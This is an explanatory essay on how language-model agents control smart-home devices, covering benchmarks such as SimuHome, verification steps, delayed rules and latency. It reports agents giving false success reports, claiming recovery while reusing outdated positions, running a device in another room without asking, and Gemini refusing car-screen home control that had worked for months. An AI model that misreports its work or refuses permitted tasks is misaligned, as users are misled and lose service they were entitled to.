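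Readings can also lag behind events. Many battery-powered sensors sleep between messages, so a temperature reading may be several minutes old. Rooms take time to warm up, so even a correct reading taken a minute after the heating starts will show almost no change.

The last problem is specific to language models. A model's context is the text it receives each time it runs, including earlier messages and tool results. If the agent read the lamp's brightness at 19:05, that reading may still be in the context at 19:15, with nothing to mark it as old.

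*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models allow for the time that has passed. Each of its 1,864 conversations ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. Every conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the question. People judged whether calling the tool or answering directly was better, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. A model's score was the average of how often it called the tool when people preferred that and how often it answered directly when they preferred that. A model that always called the tool, never called it or chose at random would score about 50%.

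The models did about as well as random guessing when the messages had no timestamps, and none scored above 65% even with timestamps. Prompting the models to consider elapsed time did little for most of them, though training them on the task looked more promising.

The models date from 2025, and the scenarios ranged from archives to stock markets, so the scores don't measure performance in homes. They are still a good reason not to let the model decide whether a reading is too old, because an outdated reading can lead the agent to the wrong device, and checking a lamp again takes only a moment. At each request, software can replace the old device readings in the context with current ones and include the time of each. This matters more as conversations get longer. Gemini for Home, for example, keeps context for 15 minutes, during which a family can change many lights.

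Newer models sometimes reuse old readings too. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents build LEGO structures with simulated robot arms. In one run, two joined bricks drifted about 21 millimetres, but GPT-6 dismissed this as minor settling and reused the old coordinates. In another, the supporting bricks had moved about 70 millimetres, but Claude Opus 5 said it had recovered and planned the next placement at the old position. The simulator returned new images after every action, so both agents had evidence of the movement. Spotting a displaced brick in an image is harder than reading a lamp's reported state, and the researchers examined only about ten cases per model, so these examples don't show how often such errors happen in homes.

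### Testing agents in a simulated home

To find out how well an agent keeps track of a home, researchers need to know the actual state of everything in it. Seo, Yang and colleagues built a simulator for this purpose in *SimuHome* (2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The simulator has 17 types of device, with attributes and commands based on the Matter standard. Each room has a temperature, humidity, light level and amount of dust.

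The simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. At each step, it adds up the effects of all running devices in a room, so two air conditioners cool it faster than one. It then moves the temperature, humidity and dust slightly back towards the room's normal values. With the default settings, after an air conditioner stops, the room takes nearly an hour to return halfway to its normal temperature. The researchers describe the physics as simplified, but it means that an agent can't expect a room's conditions to change as soon as a device's state changes.

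In their conference slides, Seo and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to "Turn on the lights and increase the air purifier fan speed". The agent sends an "on" command to the light and raises the purifier's fan setting from 60 to 70. As simulated time passes, the light level rises from 300 to 1,000 lux and the dust concentration falls from 40 to 20 micrograms per cubic metre.

The benchmark has 600 episodes, each with one request in one home. The requests include questions about the home, direct commands, implied wishes such as "It feels too sticky here in the living room", and three kinds of scheduling, which proved hardest. Half of the requests are infeasible, for example because the device doesn't exist or the air conditioner is already at its maximum.

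For a feasible command, the simulator compares the final state with the goal. For an implied wish, it checks whether the room changed in the right direction, such as becoming less humid. The agent must also have made certain lookups, such as listing the devices in the room, so a lucky guess counts as a failure. For an infeasible request, a language model judges whether the agent recognised and explained the problem.

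The researchers tested 18 models, two of which were versions of others that they had trained further. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Model | Direct command, feasible | Direct command, infeasible | Implied wish, feasible | Implied wish, infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 88 | 44 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64 | 76 | 62 | 28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86 | 92 | 80 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 | 72 | 60 | 56 |
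| Llama 4 Maverick | 88 | 74 | 52 | 36 |

Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so one episode changes it by two percentage points. GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4.1 by one episode on feasible direct commands, but succeeded nearly twice as often on implied wishes (80% against 44%).

Of GPT-4.1's 28 failures on feasible implied wishes, 20 were errors in controlling devices, such as using the wrong one or adjusting a setting before turning the device on. Only three came from misunderstanding what the person wanted. Another three came from misreading the room, and two from poor planning.

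When an implied wish was infeasible, GPT-4.1 usually noticed the problem but handled it badly, which accounted for 23 of its 28 failures. In one episode, it was supposed to raise the temperature in a kitchen that had no heat pump, and it ran the living-room heat pump instead. The agent had read the state of the home correctly, so more accurate readings would not have helped. The builder needs a rule that the agent must not substitute a device in another room without asking.

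Error messages helped the agents a great deal. In more than 40% of the successful episodes with feasible direct commands, the agent made an invalid call and corrected it after reading the simulator's reply. A product that hides the details of a failed call from the model removes this chance to recover.

### How a three-second fade lowered a score

GPT-4.1 scored 44% on implied wishes partly because the simulator checked the brightness of the lights immediately after the agent finished. The model often set dimmable lights to change over two or three seconds, so episodes counted as failures while the lights were still changing to the right level. With a three-second delay before the check, the score rose to 62%, or nine more successes out of 50.

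This also explains why GPT-4.1 did much worse in the table than its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, which changed lights instantly and scored 62% without any delay. Giving GPT-4.1 a delay shrinks its gap with GPT-5.1 from 36 points to 18, though the gap would be larger if GPT-5.1 also gained from a delay.

Seo and colleagues had reasons to check immediately, since nobody had asked for a gradual change and something else might have altered the brightness during a longer wait. But a person in the room would probably have considered those nine requests successful. An agent that checks its own work too early can make the same mistake as the graders and either report a failure that didn't happen or resend the command.

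### Scores from 2026

SimuHome's published scores all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models do better on similar tests. In *SMH-Bench*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 94% of plain commands for one device when they could query the home.

*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) used SimuHome's simulator but gave models a recording of the spoken request and a view of the room. When the speaker named the device, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it 95% of the time and met the goal 81% of the time. People who did the same tasks scored 98% and 82%. The requests included questions, delayed actions and infeasible requests, so the 81% doesn't measure direct control alone. Since people met the goal about as often, some of the remaining failures may come from the tasks or the grading.

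The same study found that when people referred to a device by its sound, several models often guessed which device it was without reading the state of any candidate, even though they could have. In one example, the agent attributed a refrigerator's alarm to the microwave because microwaves commonly beep. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the test, identified the right device in 98% of requests that depended on sound.

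Dai and colleagues ran an adapted version of SimuHome with models from the second half of 2026. They also varied the harness, the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. GPT-6 Astra scored 92% in one harness and 99% in another, while Claude Opus 5 scored 94%, 91%, 75% and 45% in four harnesses. The best scores suggest large progress since 2025, but they aren't directly comparable with the original SimuHome results. Dai and colleagues used only 10 to 30 cases for each combination of model and harness, and a score such as 99.05% from so few cases must include partial credit, which the original benchmark doesn't give.

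The 49-point range for Claude Opus 5 matters more to a builder. The model was the same each time, so most of the difference must come from the surrounding software, and some from chance.

All these simulators give the model more accurate information than a real home would. SimuHome, for example, updates every sensor to the true value at each step, and its design doesn't include lost connections or people using wall switches. High scores in these simulators mean that a good model can usually control a device when its information is accurate. The failures people report at home may therefore come more from bad records, broken connections and the software around the model than from the model itself, although products may also use smaller, faster models than those tested.

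### False success reports

In a false success report, the agent says it has done something when the device did not change. An earlier test of Gemini for Home found this with lights. *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) describes complaints about the same problem in September 2026 from dozens of people who used Gemini on smartwatches running Google's Wear OS. The person who first posted about it had the problem with lights, air conditioning, a vacuum cleaner and other devices. Most of the complaints came from owners of Google's Pixel Watch, but some came from owners of Samsung and OnePlus watches.

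The devices still responded to Gemini on a phone or smart speaker and to the Google Home app on the watch, so they and their connections were working. The fault was probably in how Gemini on the watch passed on its commands. Reading the lamp's state after the command would probably have revealed the problem, since a lamp that never received "off" would still have reported that it was on.

*Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) reports that by 18 September Google had said the fault was fixed. Some drivers then found that Gemini refused to control their homes through Android Auto, Google's system for car screens. Gemini told one driver that it "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving", although the feature had worked for months.

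After the refusal, the driver at least knows that nothing has changed. But someone on the way to the airport who asks a watch to turn off the heating, and hears that it is off, has no reason to check.

Neither article gives a cause for the watch fault, but an agent can falsely report success in several ways. The model may write "Done" without making a tool call. The platform's server may return "success" to mean only that it accepted the command. Or the agent may read a record that already contains the new setting because the platform entered it before the device confirmed the change. Seo and colleagues told the models, "Never claim successful operations without confirmation". This instruction is sensible, but it works only if the model follows it and the confirmation is real.

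### Checking before and after an action

A builder can prevent many of these errors with a procedure of four steps:

1. Read the device's current state.
2. Send an absolute setting, not a toggle.
3. Read the state again once the device has had time to change.
4. Tell the person only what the readings support.

Besides helping the agent interpret the request, the first reading shows whether the device needs turning on before it will accept a setting, and gives the agent the old value in case it has to restore it later. Taking the reading adds a delay and can add text for the model to process. In *SMH-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text) when it received the whole home's state in advance, and 3,400 when it had to look things up. Gemini 3.1 Pro used fewer tokens when it looked things up, 3,400 instead of 6,000. The platform can reduce the delay by subscribing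 to changes and keeping the latest values ready.

Checking a device's recorded state first can't reveal a change that hasn't reached the record, so the agent shouldn't skip a simple command just because the device already seems to be in the right state. If someone says "turn off the lamp" and the record shows it as off, the person may be looking at a lamp that is on, and sending "off" again does no harm.

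Matter's on/off cluster offers both "off" and "toggle" commands. "Off" is safe to repeat because it is idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether the agent sends it once or several times. "Toggle" reverses the device's current state, so it does the wrong thing when the agent's record of that state is wrong. If the agent has a lamp recorded as on when it is already off, a toggle meant to turn it off will turn it on. A toggle also goes wrong when a reply gets lost and the software sends the command again, because the second toggle cancels the first.

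A command that sets a value is safer to repeat than one that changes it by some amount. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and someone wants it a degree warmer. If the agent sends "raise by one" and has to repeat it, the target may end up at 22. If it reads 20 and sends "set to 21", a repeat changes nothing. But the agent can overwrite another person's choice. If somebody turns the dial to 23 just after the agent reads 20, "set to 21" will undo that. Reading the thermostat again afterward won't reveal the problem, because it will correctly report 21.

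Some actions, such as brewing a coffee or starting a timer, have no absolute form. *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Gemini Live sometimes heard its own spoken confirmation on Google's speakers and created a duplicate timer. Repeating "turn off the lamp" would have changed nothing. For actions without an absolute form, the software can give each request an identifier and ignore a second call with the same one. This stops automatic retries from running the action twice, but it wouldn't have prevented the duplicate timer, because Gemini treated its own voice as a new request.

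For the second reading, the agent needs to know how long to wait and which attribute to read. A lamp may take a few seconds to fade, and Matter's level cluster has an attribute for the time remaining. Some devices store the setting separately from the result. A Matter fan has one attribute for the requested speed and another for the current speed, and an agent that reads the requested speed learns only that the fan received its instruction. After changing the heating target, the agent can confirm the new target at once but shouldn't keep the person waiting until the room is warm.

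The second reading takes longer than the first because the device has to finish changing. Ordinary software should then compare the result with the intended setting, because models are poor at noticing their own failures. Seo and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 on 85 scheduling tasks it had failed. It fixed seven when prompted to review its work and check the home afterwards, and 52 when the simulator detected the failure and a message reported that the device wasn't in the expected state. A real home has no simulator that holds its true state, but software can still detect that a lamp reports 100% when the agent requested 40%.

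Even a perfect comparison depends on the device's own report. A smart lock may report that it is locked because its motor has run, even though the bolt has jammed against the frame. A faulty thermometer will give the same wrong value no matter how often the agent reads it. A smart plug can correctly report that it is on while the lamp plugged into it has a dead bulb. Exposing these faults requires separate evidence, such as a sensor on the door, a second thermometer or a power meter that shows the lamp drawing no current. These extra devices cost money and can fail themselves, so they make more sense for a front door than for a bedside lamp.

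The agent's final reply should match the evidence. If the lamp reports that it is off, the agent can say "The lamp is off." If the lamp hasn't responded, it can say "I sent the command, but the lamp isn't responding." For the infrared air conditioner, it can say only that it sent the signal. People would soon tire of hearing full sentences after every command, so the agent can play a short tone when the second reading matches and save the sentences for when something is wrong or unknown. For the front door, it should say "The lock reports that it's locked," and a person who needs to be certain should still try the handle.

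## Commands that run later

Someone who says "turn off the lights" is usually in the room and can see whether it worked. If they say "turn off the lights when the dishwasher finishes" and go upstairs, the lights could stay on all night before anyone notices. The agent also has to calculate when the dishwasher will finish or define a trigger, which is an event or condition that makes the platform run a stored action. The home can change in the meantime. For example, someone may be reading in the kitchen when the dishwasher finishes.

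### A dishwasher that finishes late

Suppose someone makes this request at 20:10, when the dishwasher reports 50 minutes remaining. The agent could schedule the lights to go off at 21:00, or it could store a rule that turns them off when the dishwasher finishes. At 20:30, another person pauses the dishwasher for 12 minutes to add a pan.

| Time | Dishwasher | Lights with a calculated time | Lights with an event trigger |
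|---|---|---|---|
| 20:10 | 50 minutes left | On, due off at 21:00 | On |
| 20:30 | Paused, 30 minutes left | On, due off at 21:00 | On |
| 20:42 | Running again, 30 minutes left | On, due off at 21:00 | On |
| 21:00 | 12 minutes left | Off, too early | On |
| 21:12 | Finished | Off | Off, as requested |

The agent's arithmetic was correct at 20:10, but the pause made the answer wrong. The event trigger avoids this error because it doesn't depend on a prediction.

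Event triggers can go wrong in other ways. If the agent defines the trigger as "the dishwasher stops running", the pause at 20:30 will turn the lights off. If the dishwasher had already finished before the request, the rule would not run until the next wash, perhaps tomorrow. The agent can avoid both mistakes by specifying the end of the cycle and reading the dishwasher's state before it stores the rule. But if the dishwasher loses its connection at 21:05, the platform may never receive the signal that it finished, so the rule also needs a fallback, such as a message at 22:00.

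A clock time is still the right choice for "in ten minutes" or "at seven", provided the clock is correct. On 1 November 2026, some Google Nest and Lenovo devices wrongly changed their clocks in parts of Canada that keep daylight saving time all year. *Google fixes daylight saving time bug affecting smart home devices* (Keverenge, 2026) described disrupted automations, odd thermostat schedules and alarms that went off an hour late. Some Lenovo clocks showed the wrong time even when Google Assistant had the right one, so asking the assistant for the time wouldn't have revealed the fault. Google said the bug affected a small subset of devices, and announced a fix within the week.

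Event triggers also had a fault that September. Google's Clock app lets people attach a routine to an alarm, for example to turn on the lights when they dismiss it. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs* that some of these routines had stopped running. The fault was intermittent, and removing recent updates to the Google app fixed it for only some people. Google acknowledged the problem and said it was working on a fix. These routines were for the older Google Assistant, so a better language model probably wouldn't have helped.

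### Scheduling in SimuHome

Seo and colleagues tested three kinds of scheduling in SimuHome, their simulated home. Some requests gave a time, such as "in ten minutes". Others linked an action to the end of an appliance's cycle. The rest required the agent to coordinate two appliances, for example by making the dishwasher finish at the same time as the washing machine. These are some of the success rates, in percent, with feasible requests before the slash and infeasible ones after it:

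| Model | At a given time | After an appliance finishes | Two appliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 / 14 | 18 / 10 | 32 / 8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26 / 40 | 40 / 20 | 10 / 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 / 12 | 46 / 34 | 34 / 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 / 94 | 60 / 76 | 46 / 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60 / 100 | 72 / 92 | 56 / 44 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 completed 84% and 86% of feasible direct commands, but successfully coordinated two appliances in only 34% and 56% of feasible cases.

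Many of these requests are harder than what most people would ask a smart speaker to do. One required the bathroom to be in the right state at four different times. The agent had to start the fan at 30% in nine minutes, raise it to 40% seven minutes later, turn on a dim light 28 minutes from the start, and brighten it 17 minutes after that. GPT-5.1's 60% is therefore not its expected success rate on simple requests, such as turning the lights off in ten minutes.

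SimuHome's scheduler accepts only a clock time. To run a command "when the dishwasher finishes", the agent must read the remaining time and add it to the current time. A platform with event triggers would remove that step. But the simulated homes have no residents who might pause the dishwasher, so a correctly calculated time stays correct.

The infeasible requests contain a contradiction about time. For example, a person says it's 6 p.m. and asks for the kitchen light to come on five minutes later, at 6:05, but the clock shows a different time. The agent should point this out before it schedules anything. GPT-5.1 did so every time, while GPT-4.1 failed 44 of 50 such requests and in 40 of them didn't detect the problem. GPT-5.1 did worse with impossible deadlines. If a person wants two appliances to finish by 5:30, the agent has to read how long each one still needs and explain that there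 isn't enough time. GPT-5.1 succeeded on 44% of the infeasible requests that involved two appliances.

### Errors that never reach the agent

GPT-4.1 failed 25 feasible requests for actions at a given time, but only two of those failures came from a miscalculated time. Thirteen came from errors in device control, such as a wrong command or a missing step. Timing was the main problem only when GPT-4.1 had to coordinate two appliances, and timing errors caused 13 of its 33 failures on those requests.

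Agents also make control errors with direct commands, but error messages helped them recover in over 40% of the successful episodes. SimuHome's scheduler confirms only that it has registered the plan, and if a command later fails, the agent receives no error. This is called deferred feedback, meaning that the result of an action becomes known only later or never reaches the agent. Seo and colleagues built the scheduler this way because on real platforms, too, a command that is valid now may not be valid in an hour.

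Missing feedback could plausibly explain much of the gap between GPT-4.1's 84% score on direct commands and its 50% score on feasible requests scheduled for a given time. If 40% of its successes with direct commands depended on an error message, it would have scored about 50% on them without those messages. This estimate is rough, and the close match is partly luck, because the 40% figure comes from several models and the scheduled requests are more complicated.

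When the researchers retested GPT-4.1 on its 85 failed scheduling tasks, it repaired most of them after a notice of failure but few by reviewing its own work. For the self-review, the simulator prompted the agent every five minutes until the scheduled time, and the agent could inspect the home and cancel anything that looked wrong. At the scheduled time, another prompt told it to check the home but didn't say whether the plan had worked. The results varied with the type of request:

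| Type of request | Failed at first | Recovered by self-review | Recovered after notice of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a given time | 25 | 8.0% | 60.0% |
| After an appliance finishes | 27 | 18.5% | 55.6% |
| Two appliances | 33 | 0.0% | 66.7% |

Self-review was also far more work, averaging between 27 and 64 steps, compared with four to seven after a notice.

Seo and colleagues treat the results with a notice as an upper limit, because even when a real platform detects the failure, the repair comes late. A delay of a few seconds doesn't matter for a lamp, but an oven that should have started at five will finish late.

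The researchers fine-tuned two open models on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1, but this helped only a little. Qwen3-32B improved from 18% to 26% on feasible requests for a given time and from 14% to 20% on those that followed an appliance's cycle. With two appliances, it fell from 16% to 12%, a difference of two episodes. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, never got above 4% on any kind of feasible scheduling. Both models improved most at recognising infeasible requests, by up to 26 percentage points in one category. The researchers say this is because checking the home and declining follows much the same pattern each time, whereas each schedule needs a new calculation.

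However, the training set had only 17 examples per category. A small model trained on *HomeBench*'s much larger set beat GPT-4o on direct commands, so more examples might also help with scheduling. Seo and colleagues suggest letting models learn by trial and error in the simulator.

Models released since then have scored above 90% on an adapted version of SimuHome, so these percentages probably understate what the best agents can now do. But a better model would still get no error message from the platform.

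### Automation in SMH-Bench

The 150 automation tasks in *SMH-Bench* include rules triggered by the clock and rules triggered by the state of the home. In one task, the agent must create a rule that sets the hallway and staircase lights to a certain brightness when sensors detect motion in particular rooms. The grader checks that a timed rule would run at the right times, or that a state-based rule would fire under exactly the same device states as the reference answer. It then checks the rule's actions. Grading this strictly may fail some rules that a household would accept.

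Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 70.7%, when it received a full description of the home and answered at once. It scored 64.0% when it had to query the home. It completed about 95% of plain commands for one device in both settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.7% in both settings, and GPT-5.4 fell from 65.3% to 49.3% when it had to query the home.

Querying helped 12 of the 13 models with ambiguous requests, but with automation it helped five, hurt seven and left one unchanged. Apart from the extra chances for error, a likely reason is that an agent can query which devices exist and what they are doing now, but not whether its new rule will trigger at the right time.

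### How people misread rules

Before language models could write these rules, people wrote their own with services such as IFTTT. Researchers call this trigger-action programming. People are fairly good at the simple cases. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) reports that participants in a 2014 study by Ur and colleagues created about 80% of the assigned rules correctly.

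Huang and Cakmak studied a confusion between events and states. An event, such as the doorbell ringing, happens at one moment, while a state, such as rain, lasts for some time. They asked 60 people online when the actions in various rules would happen. When the condition was "if it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm", 46 expected the action at any time during the hour. When it was "if it is raining", only six expected the action at any time during the rain, and most of the others expected it when the rain began or within a few minutes.

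People also disagreed about how an action ends. A coffee machine stops by itself, but a light stays on until something turns it off. When an event turned on the light, people expected it to stay on in 56% of answers. When a state turned it on, the figure was only 33%, presumably because many people assumed the light would go off when the state ended.

In a second study, 42 people created rules themselves. One task was to keep the heating off unless the temperature outside fell below 40°F, and then to set it to 72°F. Thirty-three people wrote the rule that turned the heating on, but only six also wrote one to turn it off again. Another task was to send an email on days when they got to work by nine. Half the participants wrote "if I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", a rule that would almost never run because both events must happen at the same instant.

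An agent has to interpret the same everyday language. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a study of 12 Italian speakers with no programming experience, used pairs of scenarios that show why this is hard. Rain is a state if the action is to keep an umbrella open, but an event if the action is to close the window immediately. The person may say only "rain" in both cases, so the agent must infer the kind of trigger from the action.

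Mistakes in a finished rule are hard to spot. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), Brackenbury and colleagues identified ten classes of bug, involving timing, control flow and mistaken expectations. They showed 153 people a series of rules, half of which contained a bug. For most classes, people found it harder to predict what a rule would do when it contained the bug.

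In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) watched 30 participants try to repair nearly correct rules in a simulated home. The participants spent a total of 84 hours on five tasks. In 21 of the 50 sessions without special tools, the participant misunderstood how the parts of a rule worked, and all 21 sessions failed. Each rule runs independently, but some participants believed that a rule closing the blinds at 10 p.m. would stop another rule from opening them later that night.

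Two other groups used tools that suggested repairs, and they did better overall. Participants who misunderstood the parts of a rule still solved the task in more than half of those sessions, because they only had to choose a repair. But misreadings, such as taking "above" for "below" or "open" for "close", appeared in one session without the tools and dozens of times with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people read a rule less carefully if they didn't write it. The tools could also show how a repaired rule would have behaved in the past, but participants looked at this preview in only nine of 100 sessions.

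One of the tools in the study looked for moments when the person had reversed an automatic action, such as closing a blind that had just opened. It was much less help when nobody saw the action happen, for example if a door had stood open all night and the person found out in the morning.

### When a language model writes the rule

With a language model, people can describe a rule in their own words. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming*, presented AwareAuto, a system that turns speech and gestures into complex rules. They first analysed 205 examples of people creating rules in a real smart home. One person pointed at a ceiling light and said, "Turn on this light at this time every day." The sentence doesn't specify the light or the time, so the system has to infer both from the situation. Another person described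 a sleep mode that would start when they lay on the couch, then changed their mind about the couch.

AwareAuto infers what the person wants, then checks whether the home can do it. If details are still vague, it guesses and prompts the person to clarify. It got 91.7% of complex rules right across nine types. Its errors included invented details and wrong links between triggers and actions. The score is encouraging, but it only measures whether a rule matched the person's intention and was feasible. It doesn't measure whether the rule worked properly in the following weeks.

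*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, a system that splits a request into small tasks, such as "adjust the air conditioner temperature", and stores the device commands for each. When a later request needs the same task, it reuses those commands with new values. For a rule, it separates the trigger from the action and breaks down each. The system installs the rule only after the user has reviewed the whole proposal once and made any changes.

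In tests on Samsung's SmartThings platform, IoTGPT's success rate was up to 85% higher than those of earlier systems, though the typical improvement may be much smaller. Fifteen people who tried it reported less mental effort. Reuse seems particularly valuable for delayed actions, because a command that has already worked while someone was watching is less likely to fail later when no one is. The single review is also convenient, but Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that people will miss some mistakes in it.

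The model must also write in the platform's own format, which even experienced people get wrong. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) examined bugs in rules for Home Assistant. One person wanted a rule to run after an office had been empty for an adjustable number of minutes, but chose a type of trigger that didn't accept an adjustable value. Others made the old mistake of confusing events with states when they mixed up waiting for an event and waiting for a condition to become true.

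### What to store with a rule

For the dishwasher request, an agent could store more than a trigger and an action:

| Part of the rule | Dishwasher example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The dishwasher completes its cycle |
| Condition | The kitchen is empty |
| Action | Turn off the kitchen lights |
| Check | Read the lights' state a few seconds later |
| If something fails | Send a message to the person who asked |
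| Expiry | After one run, or at midnight |

The agent can test the rule in a simulation before storing it. Seo and colleagues propose running each plan in a fast simulation of the home, letting the agent fix any problems, and repeating the simulation later as conditions change. An older tool, EUDebug, checked people's rules for possible problems and let them step through what would happen. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) found in a small study of 15 people that the tool helped them notice and understand problems.

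A full simulation needs an accurate model of the home, and it can't predict that someone will add a pan. A simpler check covers the parts that rarely change, such as whether the lamp accepts a brightness setting and whether the value is in range. Control errors caused 34 of GPT-4.1's 85 failures on feasible scheduling tasks, so the simpler check could prevent a good share of those failures. The software should also compare each new rule with the existing ones. *SHACR* (2026) gives the example of an apartment entrance where three rules share a sensor and together leave the apartment unsecured, though no single rule causes the problem.

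The agent should then describe the rule in plain words, including how it ends, such as "When the dishwasher finishes tonight, I'll turn off the kitchen lights." For the heating rule, it should add that it will turn the heating off once the weather warms up. The reply itself should include the important details, since so few people opened Zhang and colleagues' preview. For a lasting rule, one example from the home's history could help, like "This would have run four times yesterday."

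The platform should check the conditions again when the trigger fires. Ordinary software can do this more predictably than a language model called again to process the request. The builder also has to decide what happens if the condition isn't met. If someone is in the kitchen at 21:12, the rule could wait until they leave, or it could expire, which will leave the lights on all night. The user never mentioned an empty kitchen, so the agent should either tell them about this condition or leave it out.

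After the action, the platform can compare the lights' reported state with the intended one and resend "off" if they differ. If that fails, it should notify the person, probably on their phone, since they may be asleep or away. When a longer routine stops halfway, the message should list the steps that ran, because someone may need to undo them. A rule that never fires, as with Google's alarm routines, is harder to catch because there is no failed command to report. For important rules, the platform can send a warning if the trigger hasn't occurred by a set time.

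Finally, if someone asks the agent to turn off the lights when the dishwasher finishes tonight, the agent should not create a rule that turns them off after every wash. It can make the rule expire after one run, or at midnight if the dishwasher never finishes. Anyone in the household should be able to find and cancel rules that are meant to last, for instance by asking what the home is scheduled to do today.

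Evaluators can test delayed commands without waiting for hours by using a simulator that speeds up time. They should change conditions in the home between the request and the action, because a test in which the evening goes as planned shows only that the agent can calculate when to act. For example, they could pause or disconnect the dishwasher, put someone in the kitchen, or move the clock across a daylight saving change.

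## Responding quickly enough

Latency is the time from the end of a request to the device's response, and people accept more of it for some requests than for others. Someone who asks for the kitchen lights to go off after the dishwasher finishes won't mind whether the agent takes one second or ten to store the rule, but someone who asks for light in a dark hallway will.

### How long people will wait

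A wall switch, the standard of comparison for lights, works almost instantly. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt et al., 2026) reviews decades of research on computer delays. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, a delay of more than about one second interrupts a train of thought, and after ten seconds attention drifts. Direct control, such as dragging or scrolling, needs a response within 200 milliseconds. These figures come from work with screens, but pressing a switch is probably similar. People are a little less sensitive to delays when they wait for information. *Are we collaborative yet?* (2026) describes a web search experiment in which people didn't reliably notice delays under half a second but did notice delays over one second.

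Pauses can be longer in speech. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to virtual reality characters whose replies were generated by a language model. Each person met nine characters, which answered after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, a character did nothing, showed a loading icon with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see..."

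Afterwards, 31 of the 54 chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with the longest delay as their least favourite. Chance would give about 18 in each case. People also rated the slowest characters as less competent than the fastest when nothing filled the wait. Maslych and colleagues recommend staying under four seconds, but they tested only three delays, so the limit is approximate. *Sustainable Cloud Services for Verbal Interaction with Embodied Agents* (2022) cites earlier experiments in which people became less satisfied with a talking robot once it took more than two seconds to respond.

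For longer tasks, a delay can even improve people's opinion of the answers. Tan and colleagues had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or advising a coworker. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People in the two-second group rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did, although the same model wrote them all. Many took a delay as a sign of deliberation, but some of the long waits caused frustration or doubts about reliability.

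An agent that plans a week of heating might get the same patience, but nobody needs a lamp to seem thoughtful. These targets fit the evidence, although none of the experiments took place in a home:

| Request | Reasonable target | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a switch or a button in an app | Under 0.2 seconds | Direct control on screens |
| A spoken command for one device | Under 2 seconds, and 4 at most | Conversations with robots and virtual characters |
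| A plan or a complicated routine | About 10 seconds, or longer with an explanation | Writing and advice tasks |

### How a slow response causes mistakes

Maslych and colleagues cite studies in which people took a robot's long silence as a sign of an error. Someone who thinks a command has failed will try again, possibly while the first command is still on its way.

If a user repeats "make it a bit brighter", the brightness can go up twice, though repeating "turn off the lamp" does no harm. Google seems to have noticed people repeating themselves. In its May 2026 notes, which Droid Life reproduced, it promised faster alarms and timers, "reducing wait times and the need to repeat yourself".

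People also stop waiting for the assistant and use a switch. Suppose someone asks for the hallway light at 23:00:00 and gets no response. Five seconds later they press a smart button by the door to turn the light on, walk through, and press it again to turn the light off. At 23:00:14 the agent's delayed "on" command arrives, and the light stays on in an empty hallway all night. The agent chose the right command, but it arrived after the person no longer needed the light.

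Talking over the assistant causes a similar problem. If a person says "turn off the kitchen" and then "no, leave it on", an agent that processes the two requests separately may finish them in the wrong order.

The experiments on delay measured people's impressions, so they don't show how often these mistakes happen at home. A builder can still prevent many of them with little work. The software can give each immediate command an expiry time of a few seconds and handle requests for the same device in order, with a newer command cancelling an older one. It can drop an expired lamp command without telling anyone, but if a command to lock the front door expires, the agent should tell the person, who may have already left.

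### Where the time goes

A simple budget shows which parts of the system are worth speeding up:

Total latency = speech handling + (model calls × time per call) + device time

Suppose speech handling takes 0.7 seconds, each model call takes 0.8 seconds and the device takes 0.3 seconds. With one model call, the light responds after 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.8 seconds. If the agent instead makes four calls in sequence, to list the devices in the room, read the lights' state, check which settings they accept and send the command, the light responds after 0.7 + (4 × 0.8) + 0.3 = 4.2 seconds. Extra calls can therefore turn an acceptable delay into an annoying one even if no component gets slower. A fifth call to write the spoken reply would delay only the reply.

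Faster computers can't remove one delay in handling speech, because the software has to detect a short silence before it can tell that the person has finished. Waiting too long makes every command feel slow, but waiting too briefly cuts people off, a fault that Google said it had reduced in March 2026. Maslych and colleagues avoided this wait by having people press a button when they finished speaking. Their system then took about 1.5 seconds to recognise the speech, generate an answer and start saying it.

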